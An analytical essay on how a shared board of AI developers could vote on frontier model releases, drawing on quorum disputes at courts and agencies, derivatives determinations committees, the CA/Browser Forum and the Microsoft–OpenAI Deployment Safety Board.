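Kuo (2026), in *Judicial Bootstrapping or Constitutional Hardball?*, describes how five Taiwanese justices got round their court's quorum rule while three others boycotted. When a justice is disqualified from a case, Taiwanese law leaves them out of the count of sitting justices. In its opinion, the court treated the three boycotters the same way, so the five present became the whole court. One of the five joined the ruling but thought this reasoning groundless. The three absentees said that no ruling by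 such a court had legal force. Kuo points out that the five must defend their quorum again in every case while the boycott lasts and the vacant seats stay unfilled.

South Korea's Constitutional Court changed its quorum with less conflict. The law requires seven of its nine justices to hear a case. Three were due to retire on 17 October 2024 without successors because the parties in the National Assembly disagreed over how to divide the nominations (The Korea Times, *3 Constitutional Court justices to retire, sparking fears of operational paralysis*, 2024). Lee Jin-sook, the head of the broadcasting regulator, was among those waiting for a hearing. The Assembly had impeached her within days of her appointment, and she couldn't return to work until the court ruled.

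Three days before the retirements, the justices suspended the seven-justice rule for seats left vacant by the end of a term. They were unanimous and compared the harm from two possible mistakes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Grants Injunction in Favor of Broadcasting Commissioner Lee Jin-sook* (2024). If they kept the rule and later found it unconstitutional, Lee would already have lost her right to a prompt trial. If they suspended it and later upheld it, they would have done little damage, because they could gather evidence at once and wait for new colleagues before deciding the case. They also criticised the law for providing no substitute justices.

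The suspension let fewer justices hear a case but did not change how many had to agree. President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, when only six justices were sitting. Won (2025), in *Constitutional Court Appointments and Acting Presidents in South Korea*, notes that removing a president takes six votes, so any one of the six could have kept him in office. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the justices disagreed about whether so few of them should rule.

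One acting president of South Korea refused to appoint the Constitutional Court's three missing justices, and the next appointed two of them. That gave the court enough justices to meet the quorum rule it had suspended. In April 2025 it voted 8–0 to remove President Yoon, according to ICONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*.

An AI board could write the Korean solution into its charter from the start. A smaller group could collect evidence and question the applicant while seats were empty, but only a full quorum could approve a model. The charter should also name substitutes and have one replace any member who misses two meetings without a good reason. Otherwise the attending members may have to decide, as in Taiwan, whether absent members still count toward the quorum.

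### Who has to be present

A quorum can also require particular kinds of member. In the United States, ethics committees called institutional review boards approve research on human subjects. Federal rules require a majority of members at a meeting of the full board, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific. If the only nonscientist present leaves, the remaining members can't vote on any more studies. Members who stand aside because of a conflict of interest don't count towards the quorum.

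On a mixed AI board, a quorum of six could consist of four developers and two independent members. The charter could prevent developers from outnumbering independents at any meeting by requiring at least four of the five independents to attend. It could also require a security specialist to attend, so that the board has expert advice when it votes on a model's safeguards.

Requiring certain kinds of members to attend lets them block a decision by staying away. If the board has only one security specialist, that person can stop a release by missing the meeting, without giving a reason or casting a recorded vote. If at least one developer must attend, the four developers can stop the board from acting by all staying away. Allowing substitutes solves the first problem, but the second is a good reason not to require any developer to attend.

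The rules need a separate clause for recusal. If the applicant's member can't count towards a quorum of six, only the eight other members can, so three absences among them stop the meeting instead of four.

### Agencies that lost their quorum

The National Labor Relations Board, which settles disputes between American employers and unions, has five seats and a quorum of three. In December 2007 it had four members and expected to lose two. The four delegated all the board's powers to a group of three of them, because the law let any two members of such a group act for the group. Days later the third member's appointment expired. The remaining two decided almost 600 cases over the next 27 months.

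New Process Steel, a company that had lost two of those cases, argued that the two members had no authority to decide them. Five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed in *New Process Steel, L. P. v. NLRB* (2010). They held that two members could act while the third stood aside from a case, but not once the third seat was empty. The majority pointed out that otherwise the board could satisfy the law by including a third member for one minute before that member's term ended. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, thought the text allowed what the board had done. He argued that a quorum is only a minimum, and that Congress surely didn't intend the board to stop operating for long periods.

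The majority did not address whether the two members had decided the cases well. A developer refused by an AI board with too few members could challenge the decision on the same ground, and so could opponents of an approval. The safest protection is a charter that states exactly what the remaining members may do.

The labor board lost its quorum again in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed one of its members, Gwynne Wilcox. It regained one on 7 January 2026. In between, its regional offices still investigated some complaints and ran workplace elections, but nobody could issue the board's final decisions, according to National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026). In 2010, the Supreme Court had left open whether staff could keep using powers delegated to them if the board lost its quorum. The board said that its regional directors could, in its first published decision of 2026,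 according to Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026). A similar delegation would help a frontier AI board only if its members were willing to let staff approve models.

A rule that requires a fixed number of votes becomes stricter whenever a seat falls vacant. The National Labor Relations Board now has four members, according to The Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026), and by custom it overturns its own precedents only with three votes. Between January and August it had two Republicans and one Democrat, so all three had to agree to overturn a precedent. The Republicans could only add footnotes naming the precedents they wanted to revisit, until a third Republican arrived in August.

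The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, still lacks a quorum. It needs four of its six members and has two. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reports that the commission hasn't been able to open an investigation, impose a fine or issue formal advice since May 2025. Over the previous year it had resolved 180 cases, with penalties totalling about $1 million. Its backlog has doubled in a year, from 154 cases to 307. Two members of Congress asked the commission in July to help stop AI chatbots from giving voters false information, and one of the remaining commissioners replied that the commission "cannot proceed".

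Some of the cases may never be decided, because nearly a third of the backlog is close to the five-year limit for bringing a case (Greenwood 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). President Trump nominated two Republicans to the FEC in February 2026, but the Senate didn't hold a hearing for them until 17 November (Greenwood 2026, *Senate Panel Holds Long-Awaited Hearing for Trump's FEC Picks*). A committee sent both nominations to the full Senate on 1 December.

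Confirming them would restore the quorum, but the commission would still struggle to act. The law requires four votes for most important decisions, so with two Republicans and two Democrats in office, every commissioner would have a veto.

A president can also empty a commission directly, by dismissing its members. In July 2026 the Election Assistance Commission, which certifies American voting systems, lost its three remaining members. President Trump dismissed two and the third resigned, according to NHPR's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026). A Supreme Court ruling the month before had given presidents more freedom to remove members of independent agencies.

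Whoever appoints an AI board could use vacancies in the same way. Leaving seats empty would halt every release without anyone announcing a ban if models need the board's approval, or end oversight if models can go ahead unless the board objects. Letting members serve until a successor arrives prevents the easiest method, which is to let terms expire, but members could still resign or be dismissed. A charter could also let a second body fill any seat that has been empty for 60 days.

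### When a full board can't agree

Even with all six seats filled, the Federal Election Commission often reaches no decision. No more than three commissioners may belong to the same party, and opening an investigation takes four votes, so a 3–3 split blocks it. When the commission then dismisses the complaint, courts treat the reasons given by the three who voted against investigating as the commission's own.

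For years, the default of no investigation after a deadlock had favoured one side. In the early 2020s, Democratic commissioners, on the other side, used the deadlock themselves by refusing to vote to close some of the cases. When complainants sued the commission for doing nothing, it failed to defend itself, which could eventually allow a complainant to sue the accused directly.

An AI board would face the same choice of default. The US Food and Drug Administration uses both defaults. A company can't sell a new medicine until the agency approves it, however long that takes. But the company may start testing an experimental medicine on people 30 days after submitting its plans unless the agency puts the trial on hold. The difference makes sense because a trial involves relatively few people, under supervision, while a medicine on sale may reach millions.

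The default matters a great deal for the hypothetical board, whose members each approve 80% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. Suppose its charter requires six votes for the board to act. Six members must then vote yes to release a model if models wait for approval, or vote no to stop one if models proceed by default.

| Members voting | Safe models released if they wait for approval | Unsafe models released if they wait for approval | Safe models released if they proceed by default | Unsafe models released if they proceed by default |
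|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 91.4% | 2.5% | 99.7% | 27.0% |
| 7 | 57.7% | 0.4% | almost 100% | 67.1% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

When every member votes, changing the default from refusal to approval raises the share of unsafe models released from 2.5% to 27%. It also lets through about eight more safe models in every hundred. If nine in ten applications are safe, the change is worthwhile only when a false approval is less than about three times as bad as a false refusal. As attendance falls, defaulting to refusal leads to more false refusals and defaulting to approval leads to more false approvals, so the choice matters more for a board that expects absences.

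### Consensus and reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization normally decides by consensus, so any government at the meeting can block a decision. Its Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, should have seven members, and three of them must hear each appeal. Since 2017 the United States has blocked new appointments, complaining that the body had exceeded its powers. By 11 December 2019 only one member was left, and the body could no longer hear new appeals. A government that loses a dispute can still file an appeal that nobody can hear, and the ruling against it is not binding while the appeal is pending.

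The same organisation uses the opposite default for rulings. A panel of trade experts hears a dispute and writes a report, which the members adopt unless a party appeals or every government present agrees to reject it. Under this rule, called reverse consensus, the winning government would have to join in rejecting its own victory, so adoption is practically automatic, and the members have never rejected a report this way. Before 1995, adoption required consensus, so the losing government could block it alone.

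Reverse consensus moves power from the members to whoever writes the report. On an AI board, independent evaluators might recommend stopping a release, and their recommendation could take effect unless all nine members voted to reject it. One member could then block the release even if the other eight supported it. If the evaluators were wrong about a safe model, the hypothetical board would overrule them only 13% of the time. Requiring seven votes instead of nine would raise that to 74%.

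The rule would be far more dangerous for recommendations to approve. A release would go ahead if even one member supported it, and an applicant with a vote would always support its own release. Even if the applicant were excluded and nine independent members voted, the board would still let through 96% of the unsafe models that evaluators had wrongly passed.

### How the default affects what an applicant offers

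Most applicants would change their plans before they lost a vote. How much they change depends partly on what happens if they don't.

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled this kind of bargaining in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). An official who wants the largest possible budget makes voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If they refuse, spending returns to a level fixed in advance. The result depends on one pivotal voter, whose ideal budget is m and who dislikes a budget above m as much as one equally far below it.

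If the fallback budget q is below the pivotal voter's ideal m, the voter will accept anything up to 2m − q, because that is as far above m as q is below it. The further the fallback is below the ideal, the more the official can get. If the ideal is $10 million, the official can get $14 million with a fallback of $6 million and $18 million with a fallback of $2 million. If the fallback is above $10 million, the official gains nothing by offering less and leaves it in place.

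An AI developer that proposes its own safeguards is in a similar position, except that it wants the fewest safeguards instead of the most money. Suppose the board is deciding how many weeks a model should spend with a small group of testers before general release. The developer would prefer none but plans two if the board does nothing. The pivotal board member would prefer 12 and considers each missing week an equal loss.

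If the model can go ahead after a deadlock, the developer has no reason to offer more than the two weeks of testing it already plans. If a deadlock means refusal, the result depends on how much the member dislikes refusing a useful model. A member who thinks refusal is as bad as a release after six weeks of testing will accept slightly more than six, so the developer offers that. Changing the default therefore triples the testing period, to about half of what the member wanted.

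Three changes could bring the offer closer to 12 weeks. The charter could let the board amend an application, so that members could change the offer to 12 weeks and the developer could accept or withdraw. It could raise the approval threshold, which would make a stricter member pivotal. Or the board could refuse a weak offer and wait for a better one, since developers return with new models and bargaining continues after a vote. Romer and Rosenthal assume a single final offer, which is the best case for the applicant.

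Applicants can also try to make refusal look worse. A developer might apply just before a competitor's launch and argue that users will otherwise switch to a less careful company. If this convinced the pivotal member that refusal was only as good as a release after three weeks, the developer's offer would fall to just over three weeks. The board could guard against this by requiring applications well before the planned release date.

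### Ways out of deadlock

A deadline forces the board to vote but can't ensure that enough members agree, so the charter must still specify what happens when time runs out. If the application is then approved automatically, an applicant can submit thousands of pages late and hope that nobody finishes reading them. If it is refused automatically, opponents can block it just by delaying. Starting the clock when staff confirm that the application is complete counters the first tactic. Sending the case to someone else for a decision at the deadline makes both tactics less effective.

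That person could be the chair, with a casting vote. A casting vote only resolves ties, so it wouldn't help with a 5–4 vote when approval takes six votes out of nine. Ties are more likely after the applicant recuses itself, which leaves eight voters. If the chair voted as an ordinary member and again to break a 4–4 tie, the chair would have 25% of the voting power on the Shapley–Shubik index, and each of the other seven would have less than 11%. Developers would then fight hardest over who became chair.

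The Speaker of Britain's House of Commons follows precedent when breaking a tie, voting to allow more debate if possible and otherwise against any change that lacks a majority. An AI board could similarly require its chair to break a tie by ordering another test or, if no useful test remained, by keeping the model under its existing restrictions.

An outside referee can decide without adding to any member's power. The World Trade Organization uses one to fill its dispute panels. If the two governments in a dispute can't agree on panel members within 20 days, either can ask the director-general to choose them. That rule has kept panels working, while the Appellate Body, which lacks such a fallback, has no members. In 2020 the European Union and a group of other members agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the arrangement doesn't bind governments that stayed out. Committees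 in the derivatives industry also send some unresolved questions to external reviewers.

A referee for frontier AI would need access to confidential test results and enough technical knowledge to judge them. The charter should name a standing panel, because a divided board will probably also disagree about whom to ask. Members may compromise less if they expect the referee to favour them. The charter could discourage this by having the referee answer only a narrow question, such as whether a safeguard met the published standard.

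Temporary approval suits cases where more experience would settle the disagreement. The board might let 500 vetted users try a model for 60 days, after which permission would end unless members voted to renew it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty takes the same approach to urgent changes to training limits. Temporary approval can't work for published weights, because nobody can take them back.

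A trial release can also become permanent in practice. After 60 days, customers may rely on the model, and the member with the deciding vote would see ending access as much worse than never granting it. The developer could then offer fewer safeguards at renewal than it would have needed at the start. The board should therefore set the conditions for full release before the trial begins, and keep the trial small enough to end without much disruption.

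## How have boards of several companies voted in practice?

Competing banks and investors sit on the derivatives committees and vote on cases in which they may have money at stake. The committees send some unresolved questions to external reviewers. Companies with opposed interests also vote on the rules for website certificates. The closest precedent in AI is a joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI, but much less is public about how it makes decisions.

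### Banks and investors ruling on defaults

A credit default swap works like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower, usually a company or a government, has a "credit event" such as a missed payment. One side gains what the other loses, so they can easily disagree about whether a credit event has happened. Before 2009 each buyer and seller had to settle this between themselves, and the same missed payment could trigger one swap but not another. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, couldn't handle these swaps without one ruling for the whole market, according to *Strengthening DC Governance* (O'Malia, 2025). O'Malia heads the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body.

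Five regional Determinations Committees now make these rulings. In the original design, each had 15 votes, ten for banks that deal in swaps and five for investors such as fund managers. A ruling on whether a credit event has occurred takes an 80% majority, or 12 of the 15, as a safeguard against either buyers or sellers of protection (ISDA 2012). The committee needs the same 12 votes to rule that no credit event has occurred, so any four members can prevent a ruling either way. The ten banks can't make either ruling without at least two of the investors.

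The threshold is lower for questions that leave less room for argument. For example, the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 3 (Resolutions of a Convened DC)* (2020) lets a simple majority decide the date the committee's secretary received a valid request.

If neither side reaches 80%, the question goes to three outside reviewers. Two of the three can decide the question after an 8–7 committee vote, but all three must agree to overturn an 11–4 majority. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020) lists which questions can go to the reviewers, including whether a credit event has occurred.

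An AI board that copied the swap committees' 80% rule would probably depend much more on its referee than they do. The committees have seldom needed external review, because most defaults are clear, as when a company files for bankruptcy. Members of an AI board would have far more to disagree about when judging whether a model is safe. Suppose the hypothetical nine-seat board needed eight votes to approve a model and eight to refuse it. If nine in ten applications were safe, about 59% of all applications would get neither and go to the referee.

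ISDA's *Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees Rules* apply to swaps whose contracts incorporate a standard supplement from March 2009. Buyers and sellers of these swaps have therefore agreed in advance to accept the committees' rulings, even though most of them have no seat on a committee. A bank that votes against finding a credit event must still pay if it loses the vote.

### Greece, Novo Banco and the members' own positions

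The best-known dispute concerned Greece. In early 2012 the Greek government asked private bondholders to exchange their bonds for new ones with a face value 53.5% lower. It also passed a law that let a large enough majority of bondholders bind the rest. On 1 March the committee for Europe ruled unanimously that no credit event had occurred yet. Critics asked what a default swap was for if it didn't pay out when a government imposed losses that large, and why banks that might have bets on the result were deciding it in private.

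Eight days later Greece used its new law to force the remaining bondholders into the exchange. The committee then ruled, again unanimously, that this was a credit event, and sellers paid about $2.5 billion in total after offsetting trades were netted.

The two votes are some evidence that members followed the wording of the contract, because it is unlikely that all 15 stood to gain from both a no vote on 1 March and a yes vote on 9 March. This evidence is indirect, since outsiders couldn't see the members' financial positions. The wording was also clear in this case, so the votes show little about how members vote when it is unclear.

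The wording was less clear in the case of Novo Banco, a Portuguese bank that the authorities created from the healthy parts of a failed one. In December 2015 Portugal's central bank moved about €2 billion of Novo Banco's bonds back to the failed bank, which left their holders with heavy losses. GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street*, written before the external reviewers ruled, reports that the committee could not reach an 80% majority on whether this was a credit event. According to the article, there was nothing sinister about the split, though some people might have preferred outside reviewers to decide from the start.

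Members can vote even if they hold a position in the swaps. A strict recusal rule could leave a committee with very few voters, since the banks and funds that understand this market mostly understand it because they trade in it.

ISDA eventually commissioned a review from the law firm Linklaters. The resulting *DC Review Report* (2024) covers how the committees work, who governs them and who belongs to them. ISDA asked the reviewers not to examine the substance of any past decision, so the report can't show whether members' positions have affected their votes.

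A consultation later in 2024 found broad support for creating a separate governance body, publishing more about decisions and adding up to three independent members, according to BCG Expand's *ISDA Publishes Results of DC Review Consultation* (2024). Mayer Brown's *Comprehensive Review Of The Functioning Of Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024) describes conflicts of interest and efficiency as the market's main concerns.

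Three independent members would have little voting power under an 80% rule, because they would need at least one other member's support to block a decision. If they took three of the 15 seats, the other 12 members could still decide without them. If they joined a full committee of 15, a decision would take 15 of the 18 votes, which the original members could supply. The independents could still ask awkward questions and report what they heard, which may be more useful than their votes.

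Changing who writes the rules could matter more. Members of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees had voted on their own rules. The committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* records votes by Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan, the hedge fund Elliott and others on rule changes, and the same ballot included an amendment to the external review process. In May, ISDA (2025) published a draft that would give a separate governance committee the power to amend the rules. In July, O'Malia reported that the Determinations Committees had voted to set up this new body. The reform needed the agreement of the members whose power it would reduce, so the founders of an AI board would do better to give rule-making to a separate body from the start.

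### Certificate issuers and browser makers

A certificate lets a web browser check that it has reached, say, a bank's real website instead of a copy. Companies called certificate authorities issue them, and browser makers such as Apple and Google decide which issuers their browsers trust. Both groups belong to the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association that writes common rules for certificates.

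The Forum uses a double majority, in which a ballot needs two thirds of the votes cast by issuers and more than half of those cast by browser makers. Abstentions don't count as votes cast, but they do count towards the quorum, which is more than half of the active members. The Forum calculates the number of active members from average attendance at its last three meetings, so a company that stops attending soon stops adding to the quorum. This avoids some of the trouble that vacant seats have caused elsewhere.

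There are few browser makers, so each has considerable blocking power. *Vote Results on Ballot FORUM-022* (Zacharopoulos, 2024) reports a routine ballot that passed with the votes of 21 issuers and three browser makers. With the same turnout, any two of the browser makers could have defeated it by voting no, while it would have taken eight issuers to do so.

The two groups have argued for years about how long certificates should last. In August 2019 Google's representative proposed cutting the maximum lifetime from 825 days to 398. Sleevi (2019) argued in *Ballot SC22* that issuers sometimes misread the rules, and that shorter lifetimes would remove the resulting faults sooner.

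Entrust, a large issuer, replied that these dangers were hypothetical and that nobody had provided a full security analysis. Bailey (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, also cited polls of the customers who would have to replace their certificates more often. In a poll by DigiCert, an issuer that doesn't appear among the voters, 81% of the customers who answered opposed the change and 70% had no automatic way of replacing certificates. The polls are decent evidence that the change would inconvenience customers, but they couldn't show whether it would make the web safer.

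The ballot failed. Six years later a much larger cut passed without a single vote against it.

| | 2019 ballot | 2025 ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed maximum lifetime | 398 days, down from 825 | 47 days by 2029, down from 398 |
| Issuers | 11 yes, 20 no, 2 abstained | 25 yes, 0 no, 5 abstained |
| Browser makers | 7 yes, 0 no | 4 yes, 0 no |
| Result | failed | passed |

The issuers' votes for 2019 come from CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019). The SSL Store (2019) gives the combined result as 18 in favour, 20 against and two abstentions, so seven of the yes votes came from browser makers. Only 35% of the issuers who voted yes or no were in favour, although the combined count was close. In *Ballot SC22*, the security researcher Scott Helme (2019) counted 40 votes out of a possible 60, which was enough for a quorum, so the issuers' opposition defeated the ballot.

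The issuers' victory didn't last. In February 2020 Apple announced that its devices would reject certificates issued from 1 September if they were valid for more than 398 days. Apple didn't need the Forum's permission. Issuers could still have sold two-year certificates, but websites using them wouldn't have worked properly on iPhones. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, and that summer the Forum added it to its rules.

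### Why the issuers changed their minds

Apple also proposed the 2025 ballot, this time through the Forum. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* reports that all four major browser makers voted for it. Under the ballot, the limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

The gradual schedule probably helped. Helme's *Ballot SC22* describes an earlier example from 2017, when a ballot to cut lifetimes from about three years to one failed but a later, milder one passed. Every issuer that voted and five browser makers supported the milder cut, and Mozilla abstained.

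Issuers may also have had more to gain by 2025. Shorter lifetimes make replacing certificates by hand impractical, and some issuers sell software that does it automatically. Sectigo, an issuer that endorsed the change, welcomes the result in *CA/Browser Forum passes ballot to reduce SSL/TLS certificates* and recommends its own automated products.

A third explanation is that issuers no longer expected a no vote to keep the existing limit in place. In Romer and Rosenthal's bargaining model, what voters accept depends on what happens if they refuse. In 2019 an issuer could believe that voting no would preserve 27-month certificates, but after Apple's announcement, voting no meant accepting whatever limit a browser maker imposed. The 2025 schedule at least gave issuers four years to prepare, which they might not have had if Apple had acted alone again.

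More than one of these explanations may be true, and the vote totals don't show which. The 2025 result is weak evidence that the issuers had come to believe in shorter lifetimes. A unanimous vote on an AI board would be similarly hard to interpret if one member could impose the same result without the others.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint board to review frontier models. The review process began in 2021, according to Microsoft's update for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit (Microsoft, 2023). The two companies defined capability levels above which a model needs a joint review before its first release or before either company uses it in a product. Staff document in detail the risks they have found, how they measured them and what they have done about them, including any tests by outsiders. By the time of the update, the board had reviewed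 several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft separately reviews each product built on a model, because a product can have safeguards that the model alone lacks.

The published description covers approval of releases but not of training, although Microsoft says it works closely with OpenAI while OpenAI develops models on Microsoft's computers.

The joint board seems to have decided separately on individual changes to a model, and to have withheld approval from some of them. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

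According to the same account, Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors about this either. Windows Central, relaying the Journal's reporting, writes that one independent director heard about the test from an employee after a directors' meeting that Altman had attended.

When The New York Times reported the test in June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman first denied that the company had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft then confirmed that its search engine, Bing, had shown some users results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Microsoft said the board approved it later.

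Although Microsoft described the tests as small, users outside both companies were receiving output from a model that the board hadn't reviewed, which release reviews are meant to prevent. If a charter requires approval for a "launch" or a "major release", an applicant can argue that a small test is neither. It would be safer to require approval before anyone outside the developer uses the model, with a quick procedure for small trials.

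A related allegation came up in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that an expert witness paid by Musk's side called such conduct unacceptable if the lawyer's account was true, which is not evidence that it was. Natasha McCauley, who was an OpenAI director at the time of the alleged conduct, testified more directly about the general problem, saying the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what Altman told them.

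A shared board can send each written decision directly to the directors of every company involved, so that they rely less on one executive's word. If OpenAI's directors had received the joint board's decisions, they could have seen immediately that it had approved one enhancement, not three.

The voting rule isn't publicly known. Published accounts don't include the board's members, the number of seats each company has, or any rules for quorums, ties, or recorded dissents. If the two companies have equal votes and each company's representatives vote together, any rule that requires more than half the votes would give each company a veto. But this assumes a membership that hasn't been published, and the board may instead talk until everyone agrees. It is also unclear whether the board still exists. The companies' relationship has changed a great deal since 2023, and neither appears to have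 said publicly what happened to the joint review.

The India test suggests that the missing voting rule may matter less than whether applicants come to the board at all. Under a six-vote rule, the hypothetical nine-member board approves 2.5% of unsafe models. If one unsafe model in 20 were released without going before the board, the share of unsafe models released would nearly triple to 7.4%. Raising the threshold to seven votes would only reduce that share to 5.4%.

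### The Frontier Model Forum

Microsoft and OpenAI also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association that works on safety research and shared practices. They founded it with Anthropic and Google in 2023. The forum's *Membership* lists Amazon and Meta as the other members.

Executive director Chris Meserole leads the Frontier Model Forum, and a board of representatives from the member companies oversees him. Members' fees pay for the Forum's work, according to its *Our mission*. The founders' original plan, in the Forum's *Our purpose*, also included an advisory board of people with a range of backgrounds to advise on strategy and priorities.

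Under these descriptions, the Forum cannot block a model. The closest it comes is a membership condition. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the Forum's criteria, members must have safety reviews throughout a model's life, with the ability to delay or suspend its deployment. Each company must therefore be able to stop its own release, but its competitors on the Forum's board have no say in whether it does. The Forum could presumably refuse to admit a company without such a process, but that company could still release models.

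### Who could enforce the result

A bank that loses a vote on a Determinations Committee has to pay because its contracts with customers make the committee's ruling binding. The customers have a strong reason to insist on payment, so the committee doesn't need its own inspectors or fines.

Each browser maker can enforce rules on certificate issuers separately. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, after what it described as years of failures to meet the industry's standards. Google made that decision without a Forum ballot. Issuers take the Forum's rules seriously largely because browser makers can stop trusting their certificates, but the same power let Apple override the 2019 vote.

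No comparable outsider backed the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft controlled Bing, so it could begin the India test without any action by the joint board's members. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft might have given it some remedy, but no penalty appears in the public accounts, and the board's later approval removed much of the reason for one.

An AI board could look for companies that, like the browser makers, could make an unapproved model hard to sell by refusing it. Cloud providers come closest, since many business customers use models through them. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also developers, and some own stakes in other developers, so they would often have to enforce the board's decisions against themselves, their investments or their rivals. They also couldn't stop a developer from using a model internally on its own computers, or stop people from running published weights.

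Customers could copy the swaps market more directly by refusing to buy any model the board hasn't approved and writing that condition into their contracts. This would work better for defects that hurt the customer, such as a model that leaks a hospital's records, than for the dangers that most concern the board. If a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, most of the victims will have no contract with its developer, and the developer's customers may have been satisfied with the model.

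## Does a vote bind the developers or only record agreement?

A decision is binding if members must follow it even when they voted against it, and face consequences if they don't. Suppose the hypothetical nine-seat board votes 7–2 to refuse a release, and the applicant announces that it will launch the model anyway. Some shared bodies cannot penalize a member that ignores their decisions, while others can put it out of business.

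### Consensus and advice

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its working groups try not to decide by voting. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes their alternative, called "rough consensus". The chair asks who objects to a proposal and why, and the group discusses each objection. If the chair judges that the group has properly considered an objection and has a good reason to go ahead anyway, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector still disagrees. The objector can appeal. Chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal instead of raising their hands, as a reminder that nobody is counting votes.

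Under this approach, a hundred people in favour and five against might not amount to rough consensus, because the five may have found a technical problem that nobody has answered. But one stubborn person can't stop the work just by repeating "no", as they could if the rule were unanimity. Resnick also warns against false agreement, which can arise when objectors tire of arguing, or when two people each drop an objection to the other's proposal and leave two unsolved problems instead of one.

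A company that loses an argument at the IETF doesn't have to follow the resulting standard, because IETF standards are voluntary. But if it builds something different, its product may not work with everyone else's, which is often enough to make it comply. Safety standards lack this incentive, because a chatbot whose developer skipped a biological-weapons test works just as well with a customer's software as one that passed.

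An advisory vote is a recommendation to whoever makes the decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, may ignore the advice of its panels on medicines. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 panel meetings between 2010 and 2021. Of the 298 votes that could be compared with the agency's later decisions, the FDA followed 262, or 88%.

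The FDA followed votes for approval more often than votes against. By November 2022 it had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that panels supported, but also 20 of the 60 that they voted against. Those 20 approvals came a median of 700 days after the vote, compared with 74 days for the drugs that panels supported, so new evidence may explain many of them. An earlier study of 2008 to 2015, *Association between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, found that the FDA departed from 22% of recommendations and was stricter than its advisers in three quarters of those cases. According to Daval and colleagues, that study followed each decision for only a year, which would miss most of the late approvals.

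The 88% doesn't measure how much influence the panels had. They may have persuaded the agency, but Daval and colleagues point out that they may simply have predicted what it was going to do anyway, or that the agency may have organised meetings to get the answer it wanted. The FDA also decides when to consult a panel, and it held 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that, by the investment bank Jefferies' count, the agency rejected the advice in three of seven cases in 2025, compared with 16% of cases in the previous five years. Seven cases are too few to show a trend, but the bank's analysts also say that the FDA decided that September to phase out panels for individual drugs.

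A developer could stop consulting a board whose advice it disliked. To prevent this, the charter could list which models developers must submit to the board and require a developer that rejects the board's advice to publish its reasons. The developer could still release the model, but it would risk embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit in which the ignored warning is used as evidence of carelessness.

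### Public pledges

Companies that make a public pledge at least say what they intend to do. President Trump called the White House accord of September 2026 "morally binding", but according to National Law Review, it contains no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies. It also doesn't define an independent auditor or require anyone to publish an audit, so outsiders might never learn that a company had broken its pledge.

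A false pledge can have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives consumers, for example by advertising an independent audit that never took place. But this doesn't stop a company from openly abandoning a pledge.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause work on a model if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

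A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and the others don't, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies. But companies are most tempted to cut corners when they face competition, so the old pledge would have mattered most in the situation where it no longer applies. No other developer could hold Anthropic to its pledge, because Anthropic hadn't made it to any of them. Anthropic did delay its next flagship model in November, which shows that a company can stop without a standing pledge, but its competitors can't count on it to do so.

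### What a contract adds

A contract gives somebody the right to sue. Suppose nine developers agree not to release any frontier model without the board's approval, and one of them releases a model that the board voted against.

The other developers can sue, but they may struggle to prove what they lost. American courts normally award plaintiffs the money a breach cost them, and plaintiffs must prove the amount with reasonable certainty. If the model does no harm, the other developers have lost some customers at most. If it helps someone attack a hospital, the loss falls on the hospital, which is not a party to the contract.

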